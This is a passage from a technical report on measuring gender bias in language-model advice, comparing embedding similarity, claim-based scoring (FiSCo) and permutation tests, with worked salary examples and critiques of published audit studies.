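The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Auditors usually take 1 minus the cosine as the distance. Because embeddings capture synonyms, they would pick up more of the agreement between A and C than word counts do.

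They are much worse at detecting the conflict between A and B. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the models learning a word's meaning from the words around it, since opposites tend to occur in the same surroundings. Advice to negotiate and advice not to negotiate both mention salaries, offers and employers. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence says that research grants "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

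Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested an embedding check in a working AI agent system. The check was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning, and it flagged any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias tested. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" left the cosine at 0.96. A different threshold would hardly have helped, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the harmless rewordings between 0.87 and 0.99.

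The check did worst on weakened obligations ("must" changed to "should") and on changed quantities. Such details could easily decide the result of a job-offer audit. If a model tells men "you should ask for $93,000" and women "you could ask for $88,000", the embeddings of the two answers may barely differ.

Despite these failures, embeddings may still contain information about the advice. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing nearly every word, so the difference in wording hides the difference in meaning. Frias reproduced this pattern in tests of nine embedding set-ups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement. When reversals and restatements shared the same number of words with the original, the two best set-ups rated the restatement as closer in 79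 to 90 percent of comparisons, while others did little better than guessing. The test was small, with 10 pairs per condition and labels from one person, and it used short instructions rather than long advice.

Embeddings do better with broad differences in content. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that embedding distances between stretches of discussion were strongly associated with ratings by the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which weren't shown the distances. But answers about one job offer all share a topic, and the audit is meant to detect differences in what they recommend. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats this combination of the same claim and opposite stances as the hard case for embeddings.

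Embedding distance can make a real gender difference hard to detect, even when an auditor averages over many pairs. In the earlier example with a 22-point gap, answers to different genders disagreed about negotiating in 50 percent of pairs, and answers to the same gender in 45 percent. Suppose a disagreement adds 0.02 to the embedding distance. The average distance between genders would then exceed the average distance within them by only about 0.001, while ordinary changes in wording might shift individual distances by 0.05 or more. An auditor would need far more answers to detect the difference this way than by counting recommendations.

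Long answers add to the problem because a single sentence has less influence on the vector of a 300-word text than on that of a 20-word one. Many embedding models also cut off text beyond a fixed length, so a closing paragraph about salary could have no effect on the vector.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes how BERTScore compares two texts word by word. It gives each word a vector that depends on its context, matches words between the texts, and averages the similarity of the matches in both directions. Every word in answer A has an almost perfect match in answer B, and the only word in B without one is "not", so the score stays high.

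*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two pairs of sentences. In the first pair, both sentences describe the spread of artificial intelligence, but in different words. In the second, a woman plans a master's degree in computer science and a man plans one in engineering management. The table gives the similarity scores for each pair. Bag of words compares word counts, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE are embedding models, and FiSCo is the claim-based method that Xu and colleagues propose.

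| Measure | Same meaning, different words | Different degree, similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SimCSE | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| FiSCo | 0.89 | 0.27 |

Only FiSCo rates the first pair as more similar. Xu and colleagues chose these examples to show where older measures fail, so they are weak evidence of how often those measures fail. The second pair is also a poor example of gender bias, because the woman is a software engineer and the man is a mechanical engineer, which might explain the different degrees.

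### Gendered words and biased measures

The answer to a woman may contain "her" where the answer to a man contains "his", or repeat the name Emily instead of James. Such differences occur between genders but not within them. With enough answers, a test would therefore detect a gender difference even if the advice were identical.

Bouchard gives the example of "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". Five of the seven words match, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.71. Replacing "he", "she", "his" and "her" with the same placeholder raises the score to 1.

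Replacing gendered words with a common placeholder works better than turning the man's answer into a woman's, because "his" and "him" can both become "her". Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, found that such mismatches changed some ROUGE scores after a gender swap.

Masking can also remove differences the audit is meant to detect. If the advice includes "a women's leadership network", or a warning that women who negotiate may face a backlash, the word "women" is part of its content. It is safer to mask only the words that refer to the user, such as names, pronouns and "as a woman", and to count other mentions of gender separately. To check the masking, the auditor can copy an answer, change only the user's gender in the copy, mask both versions and confirm that the distance between them is zero.

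A measure can also be biased in how it scores gendered words. Gao and Wan took image captions that mentioned men but not women and made a female copy of each. They scored both versions against reference captions that mentioned neither men nor women, so a neutral metric would give them the same score. BLEU and ROUGE-SU4 gave identical scores in every case. BLEURT, which relies on a trained language model, scored the male version higher in 90 to 97 percent of pairs. BERTScore scored the male version higher in 56 to 59 percent, by tiny amounts.

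All the original captions were about men, however, so the female version was always the edited one. BLEURT's preference may partly have been for unedited text, for example if a swap produced an unusual description. Running the same test on captions that were originally about women would have separated the effect of gender from the effect of editing.

Gao and Wan also tested whether metrics rate male names as closer to career words and female names as closer to family words. With simple sentences, four of the six model-based metrics they report showed a statistically significant bias of this kind. Only one did when the sentences used words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names. An auditor who signals gender through names should therefore be especially careful to remove them from the answers. These metrics date from 2022 or earlier, and newer embedding models may behave differently, but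 repeating the caption test on the chosen model takes little effort.

### Comparing answers claim by claim

FiSCo, short for Fine-grained Semantic Comparison, compares what two answers assert. A language model first splits each answer into separate claims. It then checks every claim in the first answer against the whole of the second, and every claim in the second against the whole of the first. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for both steps. Each claim gets one of three labels:

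- entailment, if the other answer supports the claim
- contradiction, if the other answer conflicts with it
- neutral, if the other answer does neither

The similarity of answers r₁ and r₂ is

S(r₁, r₂) = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C),

where E, N and C are the numbers of claims labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction in the two directions combined. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each label counts towards similarity. With the main setting, α = 1 and β = γ = 0, the score is simply the share of claims that the other answer supports.

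Answers A and B each make four claims. Both advise thanking the employer, getting the offer in writing and taking a few days, but they disagree on whether to negotiate. Each answer therefore supports three of the other's four claims, or six of eight in total, so S = 0.75. A and C support all eight of each other's claims, so S = 1. Unlike the word counts, FiSCo correctly rates A as closer in meaning to C than to B, provided the model labels the claims correctly.

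β determines whether omissions count. In the pair of answers that opened this report, the man's answer gave the same advice as the woman's and added a paragraph on asking for $93,000. If we treat that paragraph as one claim and the rest as three, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, with β = 0. With β = 1, the score is 1, because the woman's answer doesn't contradict the extra advice. Xu and colleagues suggest β = 1 for uses with moderate stakes, but based on their experiments they recommend a value below 0.8, since answers rarely contradict each other outright. The lower setting makes more sense for advice.

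A single reversal still lowers S less in a long answer. If A and B had 20 claims each and disagreed on one, S would be 38/40, or 0.95. Errors in extracting and checking the claims could easily change S by more than that 0.05 difference.

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) shows how large extraction errors can be. The researchers used the open model Gemma 4 to extract subject-relation-object claims from documents, then scored each pair of documents by how many claims matched exactly. When they compared documents with themselves, the average score was 58 out of 100, because the model extracted different claims each time. The average was 71 for documents of up to three sentences and 53 for those of 14 or more. A pair that differed in one sentence scored higher than an identical pair of the same length about 40 percent of the time.

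This problem should affect FiSCo less, because it checks each claim against the full text of the other answer and doesn't need an exact match. But the checking step is also uncertain. When Xu and colleagues scored 400 pairs of answers with three other checking models, the rank correlations with Llama's scores were only 0.50 to 0.57. That leaves plenty of room for two checkers to disagree about which answers are most alike, although Xu and colleagues call it high consistency. Frias found that an off-the-shelf entailment model separated altered instructions from harmless rewordings fairly well on one set of texts (0.83, where 0.5 is guessing), but hardly at all on a separately written set (0.53).

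### How well FiSCo's scores match human judgments

Xu and colleagues tested the similarity score before using it to compare groups. They sampled 383 sets of three answers to the same question. Annotators took one answer as the reference and chose which of the other two was closer to it in meaning, or called it a tie. Two people labelled each set, and a third reviewed disagreements.

FiSCo's score agreed with the final labels in 80 percent of cases. SimCSE agreed in 77 percent, BERTScore in 76, Sentence-BERT in 69 and bag of words in 61. GPT-4o produced another 600 synthetic pairs by deleting, contradicting or rewriting known claims. On these pairs, FiSCo reached 91 percent and the best alternatives reached 83.

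The advantage over plain word counts is clear, but the advantage over SimCSE on human labels is only about a dozen cases. Xu and colleagues report a significant improvement over the second-best method, which they identify as SentenceT5, but SimCSE scored higher than SentenceT5's 75 percent. The labels are also uncertain, since the two annotators' agreement beyond chance was only 0.395, where 1 is perfect. Only 362 of the 383 cases received complete labels.

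The gap was larger on synthetic pairs, perhaps because GPT-4o created them by editing separate claims, which are the units FiSCo counts. FiSCo weights every claim equally, while human readers may give more weight to one important recommendation than to five routine ones.

### Comparing groups of answers

To test a model for bias, FiSCo takes k answers for each gender and computes the similarity of all k² pairs of answers from different genders and all k(k − 1) pairs from the same gender. It compares the two averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different variances, and flags the prompt if the p-value is below 0.05. The test wrongly treats the similarities as independent, even though each answer is used in many of them. The next section discusses this problem.

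Xu and colleagues tested this procedure on 82 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two batches of ten answers for the same persona and a third batch for a different persona. A perfect method would flag every comparison between different personas and none between the two batches for the same persona. Averaged over gender, race and age, FiSCo was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for BLEU and 65 percent for both ROUGE-L and cosine similarity.

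Their results for gender alone are less favourable:

| Method | Different personas flagged | Same persona left unflagged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiSCo | 76% | 63% | 70% |
| Cosine similarity | 60% | 85% | 73% |
| BLEU | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| ROUGE-L | 50% | 87% | 68% |

FiSCo flagged 37 percent of the same-persona comparisons, even though a cut-off of 0.05 should limit false alarms to about 5 percent. Treating the pairs as independent probably explains much of the excess. Plain cosine similarity missed more of the real differences but raised far fewer false alarms, and did better on average.

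Even the 76 percent is hard to interpret, because the personas differ in more than gender. In Xu and colleagues' example, the woman had recently graduated with excellent marks, while the man was middle-aged with more than ten years of work experience. Any competent adviser would give these two people different advice. The test therefore shows that FiSCo detects about three quarters of large differences between users with ten answers per group. It does not estimate how often FiSCo would detect a subtle difference between a man and a woman with the same career.

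Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models, all now old, using prompts that differed only in the name. The share of prompts flagged for gender ranged from 5 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 32 percent for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o at 14 percent. They interpret these shares as levels of bias and recommend larger models, particularly Claude.

But all nine shares are below the 37 percent that FiSCo flagged when nothing about the persona had changed. The comparison isn't exact, because Xu and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero and used several names for each gender. The variation within a gender therefore came largely from the names, and the false positive rate may have been below 37 percent. The paper doesn't report that rate for each model, and without it the shares can't show how much gender bias there was or which model had the most.

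### Choosing and testing a measure

The best measure depends on the kind of difference an audit is looking for. Embeddings can show that one group gets advice on a different topic, but they are poor at detecting a reversed recommendation. Claim comparison is better at finding reversals and omissions, but it requires many more model calls and introduces its own errors. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer recommends negotiating, counting the answers that do is simpler than either method.

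The same score can also mean different things for different texts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a tool that reports a fairness bug whenever the semantic difference between two answers exceeds a threshold. A threshold applied to a single pair of answers can't separate the effect of gender from sampling noise, and it may not carry over from one kind of text to another. In Frias's tests, the cosine threshold that best separated agreement from reversal shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared.

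An auditor can find out whether a measure works by planting differences of the kind the audit is looking for. For the job-offer audit, this means taking answers to an unchanged prompt and making edited copies that

- reverse the advice to negotiate
- leave that advice out
- lower the suggested salary from $93,000 to $88,000
- weaken "you should" to "you could"

As with the paraphrase baseline, the auditor also needs harmless rewordings of about the same size as the planted differences. A suitable measure assigns larger distances to the planted differences than to the rewordings. Comparing each answer with itself, as Aksoy and colleagues did, shows how much noise the measure adds.

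The full procedure also needs a test on groups of answers. Suppose the auditor has two batches of 50 answers to the same prompt and removes the advice to negotiate from 11 answers in one batch. On average this creates a gap of 22 percentage points, the same as in the job-offer example. Repeating this with many pairs of batches shows how often the procedure would detect such a gap, and the unedited batches serve as placebo pairs. The results of Xu and colleagues would be much more informative about gender audits if they had planted differences of this size instead of changing the persona's age and experience.

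The planted examples should come from more than one source. Frias tried to repair the embedding check with a rule that combined cosine similarity and word overlap. The rule was right 75 percent of the time on one set of test texts but only 53 percent of the time on another set, written in a separate session. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. An auditor who writes all the test edits in one style could therefore overestimate how well a measure works.

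The auditor should choose the measure, the masking rules and any weights or thresholds before looking at the gender comparison. With five independent measures and a cut-off of 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is about 23 percent even if gender has no effect. Real measures overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but picking the measure with the most striking result would still make the reported p-value too small.

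## Testing whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance

A distance measure gives one number for each pair of answers. An auditor judges the effect of gender by comparing the average distance between answers to different genders with the average distance between answers to the same gender. The between-gender average will often be higher by chance. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

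The auditor

1. collects n answers to the woman's prompt and n to the man's, and masks the words that refer to the user's gender
2. measures the distance between every two of the 2n answers
3. subtracts the average within-gender distance from the average between-gender distance, which gives a gap T
4. shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the answers, keeping n of each, and computes T again
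5. repeats the shuffle for every possible labelling, or for several thousand random ones.

The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, whose T is at least as large as the real T.

If the gender swap has no effect, the real labelling is no more likely than any other to produce a large gap, so its T will rank among the largest 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. This limit on false alarms holds for any distance measure, though a poor measure makes the test miss real differences. It does require the labels to be interchangeable, which is another reason to send the two prompts in random order.

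### A worked example with three answers per gender

Suppose the model advises the woman to ask for $87,000, $89,000 and $90,000 in three separate answers, and the man to ask for $93,000, $95,000 and $98,000 in three others. These figures are invented, like the rest of the job-offer example. To keep the arithmetic short, let the distance between two answers be the difference between the salaries they recommend, in thousands of dollars.

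The women's answers are 2, 3 and 1 apart, and the men's are 2, 5 and 3 apart. These six within-gender distances add up to 16 and average 2.67. The nine between-gender distances add up to 60 and average 6.67, so the gap T is 4.00.

There are 20 ways to give three of the six answers the label "woman". Exchanging the two labels doesn't change T, so the 20 labellings form only ten different splits:

| One group | Other group | Between | Within | T |
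|---|---|---|---|---|
| **87, 89, 90** | **93, 95, 98** | **6.67** | **2.67** | **4.00** |
| 87, 89, 93 | 90, 95, 98 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| 87, 89, 95 | 90, 93, 98 | 4.89 | 5.33 | −0.44 |
| 87, 89, 98 | 90, 93, 95 | 4.89 | 5.33 | −0.44 |
| 87, 90, 93 | 89, 95, 98 | 5.11 | 5.00 | 0.11 |
| 87, 90, 95 | 89, 93, 98 | 4.67 | 5.67 | −1.00 |
| 87, 90, 98 | 89, 93, 95 | 4.67 | 5.67 | −1.00 |
| 87, 93, 95 | 89, 90, 98 | 4.67 | 5.67 | −1.00 |
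| 87, 93, 98 | 89, 90, 95 | 4.67 | 5.67 | −1.00 |
| 87, 95, 98 | 89, 90, 93 | 5.11 | 5.00 | 0.11 |

The ten gaps average zero, as they should when the labels mean nothing. The real split has the largest gap and accounts for 2 of the 20 labellings, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Every man got a higher figure than every woman, but the result isn't significant at the 0.05 level, because three answers per gender are too few for any result to reach it.

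### How many answers the test needs

The smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of labellings.

| Answers per gender | Possible labellings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

With four answers per gender, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the real split has the largest gap of the 70 possible splits, because the second largest gap gives 4/70, or 0.057. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used a test of this size to compare four Western and four Chinese image generators. It tried all 70 splits, found no significant difference in gender, race or age bias, and concluded that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. With so few models, the test would have missed almost any difference that didn't produce the largest gap, so the result is weak evidence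 that the groups are alike.

The table shows when a significant result is possible, which is a much weaker condition than when one is likely. With ten answers per gender, the p-value can be tiny if the two sets have nothing in common. But if a model recommends negotiating to 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women, a test with that many answers would usually miss the difference, as calculated earlier.

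With 50 answers per gender there are about 10^29 labellings, far too many to try. The auditor instead draws B random ones and counts the number b whose T is at least as large as the real T. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The ones added to b and B count the real labelling, which is as likely as any other if gender has no effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that including it makes the test valid. Many software packages report b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth's *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) calculates that this makes most published permutation p-values too small by about 1/B, and notes that it can produce a p-value of exactly zero. The error hardly matters for one prompt with a p-value near 0.05. It can matter a lot in an audit of hundreds of prompts, because corrections for multiple tests often multiply each p-value by some number, which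 leaves a p-value of zero unchanged.

Shuffling the labels at random also adds some noise to the p-value. If the exact value is 0.05, the typical error is about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and 0.002 with 9,999. The distances stay the same in every shuffle, so running 9,999 shuffles requires no further calls to the model.

### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The gap T is half of an estimate of the energy distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) gives the definition as

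energy distance = 2 E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)].

X and X′ are two independent answers to the woman's prompt, Y and Y′ are two independent answers to the man's, d is the distance, and E is the average over all possible answers. In the worked example, the estimate is 8.00.

If d is 1 when two answers disagree about negotiating and 0 when they agree, T estimates the (p − q)² derived earlier for Counter-GAP. When the model advises 36 of 50 men and 25 of 50 women to negotiate, T is 0.039 and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.04, the same as shuffling the counts did.

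Machine learning researchers usually start from a similarity score called a kernel. A kernel k(x, y) behaves like the product of two lists of features, one for each text. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², is the squared distance between the two groups' average features:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)].

The signs are the reverse of those in the energy distance because k measures similarity. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved that the two approaches are the same. Any kernel can be turned into a distance with the formula that *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) gives,

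d(x, y) = (k(x, x) + k(y, y))/2 − k(x, y),

and the energy distance with this d equals the MMD² with that k. So an auditor doesn't have to choose between the two tests, only between distance measures.

This equivalence shows a weakness of cosine distance. Cosine similarity is a kernel whose features are the embeddings scaled to length one, so with cosine distance, T estimates half the squared distance between the women's average scaled embedding and the men's. If the two averages are equal, the expected T is zero, even if one set of answers is much more varied than the other.

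Suppose a model tells every woman to ask for $90,000, and tells half of the men to ask for $80,000 and the other half $100,000. If the distance is the squared difference in salary, T also ignores spread. With salaries in thousands of dollars, the between-gender average is 100. The within-gender average is 0 for women and 200 for men, and the mean of those is also 100, so T is zero. With the plain difference, the between-gender average is 10 and the within-gender average is 5, so T is 5. For embeddings, the equivalent of the plain difference is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and the energy distance based on it is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

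### How the distance measure affects what the test finds

A measure that can in theory detect every difference may detect almost none in a realistic sample. The clearest evidence comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which examined whether companies that serve open models run them as released. The paper compared answers from a reference copy of a model with answers from an altered copy, which is the same statistical problem as comparing answers to women and men. The alterations included compressing the model by storing its numbers with 4 or 8 bits and adding a hidden watermark to its word choices.

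Each copy of the model continued short Wikipedia passages in sets of 25, giving ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each passage. The tests compared only answers to the same passage. One kernel gave a score of 1 to two identical texts and 0 to any other pair. With enough samples, a test using this kernel will detect any difference. Another, the Hamming kernel, counted the positions at which two texts had the same token. The table shows how often each test detected an alteration to Llama 3 8B at the 0.05 level, averaged over ten sets of passages in five languages.

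| Alteration | Identical-text kernel | Hamming kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 4% | 100% |
| 4-bit compression | 5% | 93% |
| 8-bit compression | 4% | 79% |

The identical-text kernel did no better than chance because two long answers almost never match in full. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent across models and alterations. It wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of comparisons between a model and itself, close to the intended 5 percent. But its power varied widely, and it detected 8-bit compression of Gemma 2 9B only 6 percent of the time.

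Collecting more answers can make up for a weaker test. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's texts character by character, they detected the three alterations 30 to 62 percent of the time with ten answers per passage, and 96 to 100 percent of the time with fifty.

They then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. The Hamming kernel suits that task better than a gender audit. It ignores meaning, and one extra word near the start of an answer shifts every later word out of position. Their permutation procedure counts only the shuffled labellings, so it can return a p-value of zero, but they got their main results by drawing new samples from the reference model instead.

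Rauba and colleagues summarise the distances differently in their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis. They collect the same number of answers to an original prompt and an edited one, then compute the cosine similarities among the original answers and between the original and edited answers. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

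In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues started with a health question and edited the prompt to tell the model to act in some role. They expected medical roles such as "doctor" to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as "comedian" to change them. Across GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant, while five of the eight tests of other roles were. The medical roles still had divergences of 0.17 to 0.25, so a value of 0.2 on this scale can come from sampling noise alone. T is easier to interpret because it averages zero when the two distributions are the same.

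An appendix repeats the experiment with other measures. Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged two of the eight roles, while energy distance flagged all eight, including the four medical ones. Rauba and colleagues describe the significance results as comparatively consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with this gap. Changing the embedding model had a similar effect. One model flagged three roles, and each of three others flagged all eight.

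Energy distance may have been more sensitive. "Act as a doctor" probably changes the wording of an answer slightly, and its energy distance was only 0.01, compared with 0.14 for "Act as a child". But a test that gives too many false positives could produce the same pattern. Running each version of the test on placebo pairs would have shown which explanation is right.

### Dividing the distances instead of subtracting them

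In *FAIRPAIR*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) divide the between-gender distance by the within-gender distances. Unusually, they change gendered words after the model has written its text.

The model continues a sentence such as "John is a man working as a doctor", and separately continues the same sentence about Jane. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the text about John so that it is about Jane. Both texts now concern the same person, and any remaining difference should come from what the model chose to write. For each prompt, the score is

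F = B² / (V₁ × V₂),

where B is the average distance between the rewritten John texts and the Jane texts, V₁ is the average distance among the rewritten John texts, and V₂ is the average distance among the Jane texts. If only sampling noise separates the two sets, F should be close to 1.

Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on 60 occupations with 100 texts per prompt. They measured distance by word overlap (1 minus the Jaccard similarity) and by difference in sentiment. F ranged from 1.00 to 1.04 for word overlap and from 1.00 to 1.09 for sentiment, with InstructGPT highest on both. The table gives some of the word-overlap results, multiplied by 100.

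| Model | Among John texts | Among Jane texts | Between John and Jane | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 1.02 |
| InstructGPT | 78.7 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 1.04 |

Because F is a ratio, it is easier to compare across models whose texts vary by different amounts. But any two free texts share few words, so all the distances are large, and even a clear difference in content leaves F close to 1. Interpreting a value such as 1.04 therefore requires testing how often chance would produce one at least that high.

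InstructGPT's between-gender distance is 2.7 points greater than the distance among John texts but only 0.1 points greater than the distance among Jane texts. Most of its high score therefore reflects greater variety in the Jane texts. The Jane texts varied more than the John texts in all six models. InstructGPT may really write about women in more varied ways. The most frequent phrases also suggest a difference in content, with more about family and hobbies for Jane and more about finance and technology for John.

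The rewriting could also have contributed. GPT-3.5 edited only the John texts, and Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues discarded rewrites that changed too many words. Either step could have made the John texts more uniform. One of their rewrites changed "you forget something" to "you don't forget something", which reverses the meaning but changes too few words for a word-overlap filter to catch. Because only one group was rewritten and filtered, shuffling the labels wouldn't give a valid test of gender either. Starting half of the prompts with Jane and rewriting those texts to be about John would balance the effect. Masking the gendered words in both sets would avoid the rewriting.

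Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues report that the differences were significant in a t-test (p < 0.001) for every model except GPT-2. They don't say whether the test's units were occupations or pairs of texts. If they were pairs, the test probably overstated the evidence.

### Why pairs of answers are not independent

Ten answers per gender make 20 texts, which form 190 pairs. An ordinary t-test on the 190 distances assumes they are independent, but each text appears in 19 pairs, so one answer that is unlike all the others raises 19 distances at once. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) cites a comparison over all pairs whose p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.04 once the analysis accounted for items shared between pairs.

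How much harm this does depends on the baseline. To see why, suppose gender has no effect and split the distance between answers i and j into

d(i, j) = μ + a(i) + a(j) + r(i, j).

Here μ is the average distance between two answers. The answer part a(i) is the amount by which answer i's expected distance from other answers exceeds μ. In the worked example, the answer that suggests $98,000 is on average 7.2 from the other five, while the one that suggests $90,000 is on average 4.0 from the other five. The remainder r(i, j) is specific to the pair of answers i and j. The answer parts and remainders average zero and are all uncorrelated. If A is the variance of the answer parts and R is the variance of the remainders, a single distance has variance 2A + R. The share of that variance due to the answer parts is ρ = 2A/(2A + R).

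**When both genders supply the baseline**, the answer parts cancel. Write a_W and a_M for the average answer part among the women's and the men's answers. Each answer appears in equally many between-gender pairs, so

- the between-gender average is μ + a_W + a_M, plus remainders
- the average among women's answers is μ + 2a_W, plus remainders
- the average among men's answers is μ + 2a_M, plus remainders.

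The mean of the two within-gender averages is μ + a_W + a_M, the same as the between-gender average. Subtracting leaves only remainders, so the variance of T is

R × [1/n² + 1/(n(n − 1))].

The t-test overestimates the variance because it uses 2A + R in place of R. If ρ is one half, T has to reach about 2.8 of its true standard errors to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96. If T were normally distributed, that would happen by chance 0.6 percent of the time. T is in fact skewed towards high values, which could raise the false positive rate to nearly 3 percent, still below the nominal 5. The t-test is therefore probably too cautious and will miss differences that a permutation test would find.

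FiSCo uses a baseline from both groups, so the shared answers should have lowered its false positive rate. They can't explain why it flagged 37 percent of the comparisons in which the persona stayed the same, as the earlier discussion of FiSCo suggested. Perhaps the answers within each batch resembled one another more than they resembled those in the other batch, which could happen if GPT-4o wrote each batch in one go.

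**When only one gender supplies the baseline**, the answer parts don't cancel. If the auditor compares the between-gender distances with distances among men's answers alone, the difference is

(μ + a_W + a_M) − (μ + 2a_M) = a_W − a_M, plus remainders.

Its variance is

2A/n + R × [1/n² + 2/(n(n − 1))].

The t-test leaves out the first term and multiplies the bracket by 2A + R. With n = 10, ρ = 0.5, and distances scaled so that 2A + R = 1, the bracket and the t-test's variance are both 0.0322. The true variance is 0.05 + 0.0161 = 0.0661, so the true standard error is 1.43 times the t-test's standard error. A result that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is therefore only 1.37 from zero. Under a normal distribution, chance alone produces a result at least that far from zero 17 percent of the time, so the test gives more than three times the intended 5 percent rate of false positives.

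This calculation assumes that the difference follows a bell curve and that the t-test estimates the variance of a single distance accurately. Both are reasonable approximations here, since the largest term is a difference between two averages of independent answers. The same formula gives these false positive rates at a nominal 5 percent:

| Answers per gender | ρ = 20% | ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
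| 25 | 21% | 36% |
| 50 | 33% | 51% |

Collecting more answers makes the problem worse. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, but the real information grows only in proportion to the number of answers, so the t-test increasingly overstates how certain the result is.

Distribution-based perturbation analysis takes its baseline from the original prompt alone. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar describe its first version in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), using a test that shuffles the similarity scores between the two collections of answers. They justify the test by assuming that the scores are interchangeable, but they aren't, because scores that share an answer tend to be high or low together. An appendix to the same paper describes pooling the answers instead, which is inconsistent with this test.

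The 2025 version tests for a difference by shuffling the answers between the two groups and recomputing every similarity. Rauba and colleagues explain that shuffling the similarity scores instead would not guarantee a valid test, because the scores are correlated. An answer that moves between groups keeps all its distances to the other answers, so the shuffled results vary as much as the real one. This keeps the false positive rate at 5 percent even when the baseline comes from one prompt.

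The change casts some doubt on the 2024 results. Rauba and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning and counted how often the answers changed significantly. The rate ranged from 5 percent for GPT-3.5 to 45 percent for the weakest model. Some of these significant changes probably reflect real sensitivity to wording, but if the tests shuffled scores, as the main text describes, others could be false alarms.

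Taking the baseline from only one prompt has another drawback in a gender audit, where neither gender's prompt is the original. Two auditors with the same answers could get different p-values because one treated the man's prompt as the original and the other treated the woman's as the original. T avoids this by using both within-gender averages.

### Several wordings or names

Shuffling individual answers can make differences between prompts look like a gender difference when each gender has its own set of prompts. Suppose the job-offer audit signals gender through five women's names and five men's names, with 20 answers per name. Answers for the same name all reflect whatever else the model associates with it, such as age or social class. If the auditor shuffles the 200 answers one by one, each shuffled group contains a mix of all ten names, so differences between names nearly average out.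 They average out much less in the real groups, which contain only five names each, so the gap between those groups can look larger than chance even if gender has no effect.

Suppose the chance of a recommendation to negotiate averages 60 percent and varies between names with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to gender. The share for each gender then has a variance of about 0.0043, but shuffling individual answers reproduces a variance of only 0.0024. The same bell-curve calculation as before gives a false positive rate of about 14 percent, which rises to about 39 percent with 100 answers per name.

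The auditor should therefore shuffle whole names, keeping all the answers to a name together. Ten names, five per gender, allow 252 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. The table of smallest p-values still applies, with the number of names replacing the number of answers. With three names per gender, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, even if the auditor collects a thousand answers for each name.

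Published studies often don't account for repeated evaluations of the same item. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compared how models reacted to news headlines when they took on different demographic personas. Its chi-square tests pooled responses across headlines without accounting for repeated evaluations of the same headline, so the study calls them exploratory.

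When gender is stated, the auditor can write every wording for both genders, which allows a better design. For each wording, the shuffle then either swaps the gender labels on all its answers or leaves them as they are. Ten wordings give 2^10, or 1,024, labellings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.002. Five wordings give only 32 labellings, so the p-value can't go below 0.06.

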